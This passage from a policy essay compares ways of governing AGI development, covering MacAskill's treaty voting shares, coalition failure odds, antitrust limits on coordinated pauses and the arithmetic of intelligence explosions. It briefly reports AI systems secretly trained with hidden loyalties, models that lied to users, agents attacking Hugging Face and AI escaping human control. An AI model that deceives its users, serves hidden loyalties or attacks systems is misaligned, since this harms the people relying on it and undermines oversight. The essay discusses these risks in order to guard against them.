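Unsold shares would have the same effect if the project left them out of the count. Because all 23 points would start unsold, the United States might be able to pass major decisions alone from the first day. The reserved 10 per cent may not carry usable votes either, because MacAskill gives seats on the governing board only to countries that have made more than 1 per cent of the investment. A country that receives its shares merely for being in good standing has invested nothing. The table shows how the American share of the vote would rise in each case.

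| Shares that carry no vote | American share of the votes | Enough for a major decision? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | No |
| 10 points, such as the reserved shares | 57.8% | No |
| 22 points | 66.7% | Yes, exactly |
| 23 points, all the shares on sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| 33 points, the shares on sale and the reserved ones | 77.6% | Yes |

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second requirement that would solve this problem. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, with each founder counting once. The United States would need at least five other founders to agree, however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty, which is what governments would sign, omits this requirement, perhaps by oversight.

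The requirement would make the project a constrained coalition for every decision on the list of major decisions. Without it, the allies might have no reliable check on the United States. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so once the United States had two thirds of the votes, it could change the voting rules, shorten the list or extend the interim term. The project would then be an alliance that does what its leader says. The treaty could instead set the threshold at two thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The United States could then never pass a major decision alone, though it could still pass one with the votes of small states even if every other founder objected.

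Two weaknesses would remain even if the treaty required the founders' consent. The draft doesn't define "deploy". If the word covers only public release, the United States could use its simple majority to put a new model to work in secret, perhaps on AI research or intelligence. Enforcement is also a major decision, which the United States can block with its 52 per cent, so the allies could never vote to enforce the treaty against it. They would have to rely on their switches and their shares of the weights.

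### Would a coalition resist a would-be dictator?

In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar use what they call a very simplified model to illustrate their hope that a coalition would be less likely to become autocratic. They assume a 20 per cent chance at any one time that a democratic country's leader has authoritarian impulses, or is even a malevolent person like Stalin. If one leader controls the project, the chance that she tries to make it autocratic is also 20 per cent. If the leaders of n countries would all have to cooperate to make it autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2^n, which is 0.16 per cent for four countries.

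The same method works for the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. If each founder independently has a 20 per cent chance of going bad, the chance that exactly k of them do is C(9,k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k countries from nine. Adding the results for k = 6 to 9 gives the chance that at least six go bad, which is about 0.3 per cent. On these assumptions, the coalition is more than sixty times safer than a single government.

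But a rule that makes it hard to act also makes it easy to obstruct. Any four founders can block a major decision, and the chance that four or more go bad is about 8.6 per cent. They could refuse to punish a member that was training models in secret, or block an amendment to close a loophole. The American veto raises the risk to about 24.5 per cent, because either the United States or any four of the other founders could then block a decision. That is higher than the chance that any given leader goes bad. Wrongful blocking matters more if the project has to act quickly to prevent a disaster than if the danger comes from what the project itself might do.

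These calculations are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the 20 per cent, and the assumption that leaders go bad independently is doubtful. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a shared crisis, and each leader has an 80 per cent chance of going bad in a crisis and about a 13 per cent chance otherwise. Each leader's overall chance is still 20 per cent, but the chance that six or more founders go bad together rises from 0.3 per cent to about 9 per cent. More founders wouldn't help, because most of them would probably go bad in a crisis too. With ninety founders and the same two-thirds rule, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

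Some causes could affect several founders at once. A war scare might persuade all of them to accept emergency powers. Similar political movements can grow in several countries at once, and Pew Research Center found that Europeans who like right-wing populist parties are especially likely to support authoritarian systems. Allies that depend on the United States for their defence might go along with an American president whose plans they disliked. The founders might also all take advice from the same AI. If someone had secretly trained it to favour one leader, it could mislead six governments into approving a plan in good faith.

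A coalition would still be safer than one government in this example, since 9 per cent is less than half of 20 per cent. In practice, the size of the benefit depends more on how differently the members would behave in a crisis than on how many there are. A coalition of countries that have separate sources of advice and can defend themselves could be safer than a larger one that relies on the United States for advice and defence.

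### Why the United States might join

MacAskill knows that the plan can work only if it is in America's interest and American politicians can see that. The other members would share the cost and provide researchers, who might refuse to help with a project that left the United States wholly dominant. Some of the best American researchers might also be reluctant to work for their own government, or to accept strict security rules, unless other countries had some control. The most valuable benefit may be a secure supply of chips. The project could get the most advanced ones first, and members could promise not to sell any to countries that refused to follow the rules.

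The United States might also fear what its allies would do if it went ahead alone. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need, and other countries could close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He proposes that the other democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington, so they can bargain together.

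MacAskill concedes that such threats by allies seem far-fetched today. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that any country without it risked losing all its power. He considers two cases. If American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing costs would be one of the stronger reasons to join. If they take an intelligence explosion seriously, they might make much larger concessions. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is itself more likely.

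He also points out that the allies would be asking for very little, since the United States would still control most of what happened. This makes the plan easier to accept but weakens the checks. The United States may already be able to get much of what he offers while conceding less. Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration bring allies into American arrangements for chips and infrastructure without giving them a vote on any model. An administration that opposes "any form of globalist regulation" would need a good reason to concede more.

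The safeguard that matters most to the allies, the power to shut down the project's data centres, may be the hardest to get the United States to accept. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, MacAskill says the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" switches that let other founders shut down all the data centres. He suggests instead that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. An ally could then reduce the project's compute but not stop it. If the American half of the chips were enough to run the finished model, threatening to destroy the others would give the allies little leverage after AGI had arrived.

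### Amodei's entente and Bengio's network

In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an "entente", a strategic alliance of democracies. Daily Maverick (2024) summarises his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as arguing that AI's promise will come to nothing unless constitutional democracies "prevail and dominate". He wanted the West to use AI to build defences no enemy could penetrate, and the democracies to cooperate economically. Such an entente is meant to restrain autocracies more than its own members. If the United States led it and then turned authoritarian, its partners would have helped to strengthen a government that could now threaten them.

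Current Affairs objects that the entente strategy divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and would give terrible power to the American military. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, says that the research organisation RAND also uses the term "entente", while other people privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Ethics aside, he considers it fundamentally flawed and harmful to the United States' own security. MacAskill's plan is open to some of these complaints, since he also wants a project decisively ahead of its rivals and would cut off countries that refuse its terms. But he would invite China to join, offer benefits to countries that stay outside, and give America's partners some power over America.

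Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, would spread power further. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), he warned that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years and threaten democracy, human rights and human survival. He proposed a network of research labs in several countries. The labs, described in his *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, would be non-profit and independent of governments, though under strong international and democratic oversight. They would work together to defend democracy and to protect people against AI systems that had escaped human control. The design is meant to avoid both a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of economic, political or military power.

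Bengio worries about governments as well as companies. Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI’s catastrophic outcomes* quotes his warning that governments could easily use AI to strengthen their hold on power, and notes that democracies have turned authoritarian before. MacAskill relies on governments to restrain one another inside a single project, but if they all failed together, nobody else would have a comparable model. If separate labs instead trained their own systems, they could check one another's work, and a hidden flaw in one model would not necessarily appear in the others.

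However, spreading the work out would give thieves more places to steal weights from, and might make it harder for the labs to pause together in an emergency. Bengio's network would also need some protection against projects outside it. In comments to a US advisory committee, Bengio combined the network with international monitoring under a treaty, and suggested that poorer countries might sign if they received some of the benefits of AI.

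### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill only tentatively prefers his plan to the alternatives. He thinks it would be easier to set up than a UN-led project and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian states, but it would be less legitimate and might leave China to race or fight. It would do more to prevent a dictatorship than an American government project would, but it could be slower and less competent, and it would give more people access to secrets.

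He is least sure that it would be better than well-regulated private companies. Nobody has tried to govern anything quite like this before, and a single project would put the most capable AI in one place, where someone might abuse it. In a footnote to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar also recognise that governments face fewer checks than companies, so pushing for government control could itself concentrate power.

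MacAskill has since become less confident in the whole idea. In the newsletter edition, Forethought reports that he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly muted, in which case the first project might not gain an overwhelming lead. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what people want. If he is right about either, there is less need for a monopoly that could pause. He doesn't currently plan to take this research further, but he still thinks somebody should work out the details, in case a sudden change in public opinion leads politicians to set up an international project in a hurry.

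## The case for several companies under law instead of one project

MacAskill was least sure that his plan would be better than well-regulated private companies, and some of his colleagues prefer the companies. They object to putting the most capable AI in one place, and this objection applies to a joint project as well as a national one, because everyone else would have to hope that the project followed its rules.

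### What a merger would remove

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this view in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in March 2025. They use "western" to mean mostly American, since they expect no serious AGI developers outside the United States and China. Centralising would mean merging the American projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one organisation did pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Government licensing of every large training run at five companies would not count as centralising.

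Davidson and Hadshar argue that a merger would concentrate power in three ways, one of which is by removing competitors, who have both the skill to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. If a few executives secretly trained a model to favour their own interests, engineers at a rival company might find the signs and would gain by publishing them. After a merger, those engineers would be working for the same executives.

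A merger would also reduce the public's access to AI. Competing companies sell their best models because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A monopolist could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for its own research and planning.

The merged project would probably also become closer to the government. Officials will work with AGI developers however many there are, but a single project would get much more of the president's attention than each of six would. MacAskill's coalition would reduce this problem because its project would answer to several governments. But it would still remove the competitors, since its members would give up training their own frontier models.

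Rules could make a single project less dangerous. They could require it to let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and ban it from lobbying or investing in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good models, but a monopoly can ignore its charter without consequence unless someone is able to enforce it. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no convincing plan for who could do that once the project was very powerful. MacAskill's shutdown switches are one attempt to solve this problem, though the United States might refuse them.

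Competition also has a weakness, because it mainly rewards what customers can notice. Few people will choose a model because it has no secret loyalties unless someone has found them in a competing product. Davidson and Hadshar also admit that a fierce race would give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that might reveal such loyalties.

They conclude that merging is "probably net bad" because of the danger of concentrated power, but stress that this is very uncertain. They could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could protect its weights, or if regulation failed to restrain a race among companies. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10 per cent, lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought this risk much higher might accept a greater danger of dictatorship to reduce it.

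Davidson and Hadshar think designing either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen. Davidson suggests a compromise in which one closely monitored project does the pre-training and safety tests, and more than five companies finish the models and sell them. But the project would still hold the weights of the strongest models, and he would let it build AI agents for AI research, so any intelligence explosion would begin there.

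### Would one bad project spoil the rest?

In a long discussion of the note on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn of safe and dangerous AIs. He thinks attackers have the advantage over defenders, so one dangerous AI could do more harm than several safe ones could prevent. He therefore argues that people should build as few AGIs as possible. If each project carries an independent 5 per cent risk of disaster, the risk of at least one disaster across six projects is about 26 per cent.

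Davidson replied that one good project might be enough to make the others safe. It could share a method for making AI safe, or produce convincing evidence that other companies' models were dangerous. Even if it kept its method secret, its success would show that safe AI could be profitable, leaving its rivals no excuse for building unsafe AI.

The table shows how much depends on which of them is right. It assumes that each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of making its AI safe.

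| Number of projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 6 | 95% | 0.4% |

Six projects are far better than one if a single success is enough, but far worse if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Their independence is doubtful, however, as it is for the leaders in MacAskill's coalition, because companies that train similar models in similar ways could all make the same mistake.

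Davidson thinks one good project is likely to save the rest for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that might end the world. This concession is awkward because a monopoly on AI would also be most dangerous then. He has since become somewhat less optimistic about competition. The commenter pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers, himself included, had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumer pressure. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

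Other commenters thought a merger would greatly slow AI development, and one considered this its most important benefit. As an example, he blamed nuclear fusion's slow progress on a faction that had won most of the funding for one reactor design, though another commenter replied that the necessary materials and electronics hadn't existed. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would be easier to stop than many, but they would rather slow particular dangerous work than rely on bureaucracy to slow everything.

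The urn commenter also argued that rules strict enough to prevent a race would amount to centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train which models. But a licensing office that can refuse permission to train a model doesn't hold the model's weights and can't use them against anyone.

### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer would keep officials much further from AI than Davidson and Hadshar would. In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that government control would threaten free speech as well as innovation. People increasingly use AI to find information and to write, so officials with influence over AI companies could shape what people read without openly censoring anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* raises the same objection to the administration's plans to buy shares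 in the leading companies.

Thierer's main example is Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator. Thierer says Carr threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the war with Iran and talk-show hosts' remarks about Trump. But these broadcasters were private companies, and Carr used only his power over licences, so private ownership is not enough to protect speech if officials have wide discretion to punish the owners. Thierer also objects to licensing AI, and the Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* asks Congress to reject federal stakes and clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers.

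Thierer would rely on broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. Companies would keep all five kinds of control over their own models, and customers could choose among models with different perspectives. New firms could enter the market without first persuading an official that they deserved to. But a company could still train and deploy a dangerous model on its own if no general law prevented it.

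This would worry Thierer less than it worries the commenters on LessWrong. He draws his lessons from the internet, airlines and broadcasting, where customers can punish many failures by switching companies. But if one bad AGI could harm everyone, people who had chosen a safer product would suffer too.

### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more concerned with who owns the companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Ordinary company law would protect the shareholders, and the government of the host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules. He describes this as basically the status quo with improvements. He is not very confident in the plan and offers it for comparison with others.

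His model works with one company or several, and he takes no position on which is better. In the one-company version, the host government could suppress competitors and waive antitrust law, so Davidson and Hadshar's worries about a merger would largely apply. The version with several companies is closer to what exists now.

Owning shares would not necessarily give investors much control. In Bostrom's example, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry 1,000. Anyone can buy Class A shares, but Class B and C shares might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The founders could also receive Class C shares. Suppose a company has a million shares, of which 1,000 are Class C and the rest Class A. The Class C shares then have 1,000,000 votes and the others have 999,000, so the holders of a thousandth of the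 company can outvote everyone else. Bostrom also suggests that no country should own more than perhaps 20 per cent, but a cap on ownership would not prevent such a small holding from outvoting the rest unless it covered votes too. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be widely spread.

Bostrom argues that even an unequal stock market could spread control more evenly than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares. If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 per cent of the world's population. The comparison is a poor guide to voting power if some shares carry 1,000 votes. It also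 doesn't show who would gain or lose. A rich investor in Singapore would have more influence under Bostrom's plan than under a national project, while an American with no savings would have less.

Bostrom's stronger argument is that his proposal has a "dual veto". A company could refuse to develop or deploy an AI system it thought too risky, and the host government could forbid one that failed its standards. A government project would need only the government's approval. The dual veto protects against harm that either side wants to prevent, but not against a plan that suits both, such as giving the government a secret surveillance tool in return for a valuable contract.

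Some critics on LessWrong objected to who would profit. One of them, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, said the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the taxes did not amount to confiscation. Another critic feared that a company's leaders would train its AI to benefit them at the expense of everyone else, including their own shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too, and that the choice may depend on which people one trusts.

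### A runaway leader or a determined government

All these plans are weaker if one company gets far ahead. Its competitors could no longer take its customers or understand its newest models well enough to expose their faults. Davidson and Hadshar would respond with outside oversight and a requirement that the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, its competitors could always buy a model about a year behind its best.

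They think such measures could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely if governments implemented them well. But the measures would work only if officials could find out what the leading company had trained and make it sell the weights. By then, the company might be the government's most important military supplier, and officials might prefer to help it stay ahead. Bostrom likewise relies on the host government to stop a company that tries to take over the world. He recognises that ordinary regulation could be too slow during an intelligence explosion, and suggests placing officials inside the company or forming a partnership with it. Either would bring the company and government closer together, which is one of the dangers Davidson and Hadshar see in a merger.

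The government might also take over a successful company. Bostrom expects it to be more tempted to do this than to take over a defence contractor, because an AGI company could make enormous profits while employing few voters and putting many others out of work. He suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, and selling shares to influential people in many countries, who would then lose money if the government seized the company. Oil and mining companies use similar methods to protect themselves in unstable countries.

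He also thinks American property law could protect investors better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the constitutional right to just compensation is harder to remove, and foreign owners have it too. This right protects shareholders' money more than their control. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. If the government seized an AGI company, its shareholders might eventually win a fair price in court, but the government would control the AGI in the meantime.

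Keeping weights abroad might make seizure harder, but the company's home government would have to permit it. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Commerce Department's June controls barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable. A government that won't let foreigners use a model is unlikely to let a company store the weights overseas to prevent seizure.

Several companies give some protection, because a government that seized one would still face competent rivals. But if they are all American, the same president can pressure them all. They are also less independent than they look. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, and that both investors also develop or sell AI themselves. The case for several companies therefore needs a government that is strong enough to restrain the leading company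 but can't easily take it over.

### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

Competing companies also have a problem that a single project would not. As Aschenbrenner argued, a company that slows down alone could lose its place to a rival, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. This kind of trap is called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

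A binding agreement between the companies could solve this problem, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally slow down by itself, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that if several companies agreed to slow down, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

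Lawyers disagree about how a court would decide. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have proposed joint safety procedures that would slow releases only as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, so the law already protects such agreements. Cooperation can also make products worse. Carmakers worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for it.

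The uncertainty deters companies from even modest cooperation. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. In December 2024, officials withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central. When OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly worked together against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his staff were monitoring such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

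Companies and their staff asked for help several times in 2026. By June, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, called on the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

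On 12 September, Amodei made a more specific request, asking for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a narrow waiver, but that by October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

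The administration was unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep new competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. But Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a concrete concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that new guidance could follow a 2014 cybersecurity policy that lets companies share technical information about threats. That policy doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

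A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has similar limits. It would let companies share information and make agreements solely to reduce certain security risks, such as malicious code or manipulated training data. An agreement to delay a more capable model because nobody yet knew how to control it would not obviously qualify.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Davidson and Hadshar want several companies because competitors watch one another and offer the public a choice. If the leading companies could decide together how fast to advance and what to release, they would lose some of the independence that makes having several of them useful. A narrower exemption could cover only limits on the most dangerous training, require officials to attend the talks, and expire on a set date. Congress could also set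 the limits by law, and then the companies would not need to agree with one another.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks companies already have enough reason to fix unsafe models, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. But models that lied to their users have been popular, which is a reason to doubt this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in Townhall in November that the voluntary White House accord should end the "dubious petition" for an exemption, since each company had agreed to let outside evaluators in. But if evaluators find a danger at one company, they can't authorize it to agree with its competitors that they will all stop.

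## Could the leader in AI become too strong for others to check?

All the plans so far rely partly on outsiders to restrain whoever is ahead. Companies watch their rivals, allies can withhold chips, and even a national project has to reckon with foreign powers. If one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, none of this would work, and only the rules inside the project would still matter. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

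1. AI takes over the research that improves AI, and progress speeds up.
2. At that speed, a lead of a few months becomes a huge lead in ability.
3. The leader turns its ability into a larger economy and stronger armed forces than everyone else's combined.
4. It uses that strength to stop anyone from catching up.

The conclusion depends on every step happening, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each of the four steps had a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all of them happening would be about 13 per cent.

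### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies report that their models already help their researchers a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these reports. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July OpenAI said the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

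These figures are hard to interpret. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, more code doesn't always mean better research, and a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 per cent or less. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more informative. Its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models.

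AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep getting faster even if a company hired nobody and bought no more chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is r × e × c > 1, where r is the growth in the efficiency of algorithms divided by the growth in research effort, e is the extra research effort a company gets from one more ECI point, and c measures how much ability rises with efficiency. They estimate r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

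Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. If those seven points roughly triple research effort, the next tripling of efficiency will take no longer than the last. This requires each point to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

The economists estimate that the true figure is about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over those 16 points works out to about that rate, compounded. A rate of 15 per cent would require a gain of more than ninefold.

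This is an average, and the latest points may have helped more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But the economists think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work. Much of AI research is running experiments on chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and other work outside the final training runs, so researchers who work faster might just spend more time waiting for chips.

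Progress could also come in short spurts. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI can make only one cheaper. Even if AI made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before. AI might also get much better at coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, without getting much better at running a factory or planning a war.

### How large are leads now?

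No company has held a long lead recently, at least among released models. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

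The American lead over China is steadier. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A merged American project would therefore start with a much longer lead over its nearest rival than any American company has today.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how soon others can get capabilities like the leader's. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since January. In October 2025, it had put the gap at around three months.

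The gap in hacking matters more for military power. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

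But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that open models might not match those jumps as quickly. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

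The result also depends on the test. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a broader index of hacking ability.

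These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than they show.

### What a six-month lead could be worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest follower. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the follower would be 7 points behind. This is slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

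Now suppose the leader reaches a level of ability that makes its research ten times faster, so that it gains 140 points a year. The follower continues at the old pace and takes six months to reach the same level. By then the leader is 70 points ahead. GPT-5.5, which came out three years after GPT-4, is about 32 points ahead of it.

This example assumes that the fast progress lasts all six months, that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and that ECI points are still a meaningful measure so far above today's scores. The table shows what happens if the first two assumptions change.

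| Who runs ten times faster | Gap after six months |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 points |
| The leader, for six months | 70 points |
| The leader, for one month | 17.5 points |
| Both, from the start | 7 points |

In the third case, the follower then has its own fast month, and the gap shrinks back to 7 points. In the last case, the gap in ability never changes, but the follower can gain 7 points in about 18 days instead of six months.

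A faster pace helps the leader only if the follower can't share it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the follower might be able to. In its model, improvements that spread between organisations can make progress across the whole field self-accelerating, even if no single organisation could achieve this alone. A project that hid its work might then keep its lead but progress more slowly, because it could no longer build on what others learned from it.

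A tenfold increase is also a lot to assume. Cunningham and colleagues note that in August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute would even triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it 8 per cent.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Even a 70-point lead wouldn't give its holder an army or an economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how a country might turn a lead in AI into dominance without fighting anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

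Davidson's argument depends on growth that gets faster as an economy gets bigger. Today, more output doesn't quickly produce more workers. With AGI and robots, a country could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, the economy's growth rate is proportional to its size.

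Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the smaller bloc has doubled its output, the larger has quadrupled its own and has 75 per cent of the total. The larger bloc's share reaches 93 per cent once it has grown 25-fold, when the smaller has nearly tripled. The equation behind these figures soon gives infinite output, so it can only describe a period before resources run short.

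The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, everyone else could trade together and outgrow it, so it would first need to produce more than half. Davidson thinks it could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. He presumably multiplied the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, since multiplying the American share itself would give more than total world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

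The chip supply chain limits how far a leading country can go alone. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson thinks this would only delay a country that was already ahead. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would keep the same share.

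However, the damage might not be equal. Suppose the United States produced 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and the break cut its output to a fifth and everyone else's to a half. It would then produce 12 units and the others 20. Davidson suggests the United States could avoid such a shock by withdrawing gradually, but this would give its suppliers time to see what it was doing.

Building things also takes time. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, factories, machines and robots could double in about a year. In his example, a company with $1 trillion of equipment would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months at that rate. If its equipment doubled every month instead, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He has since come to think very fast doubling is more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion might come before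 the building began. But people can still obstruct construction. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

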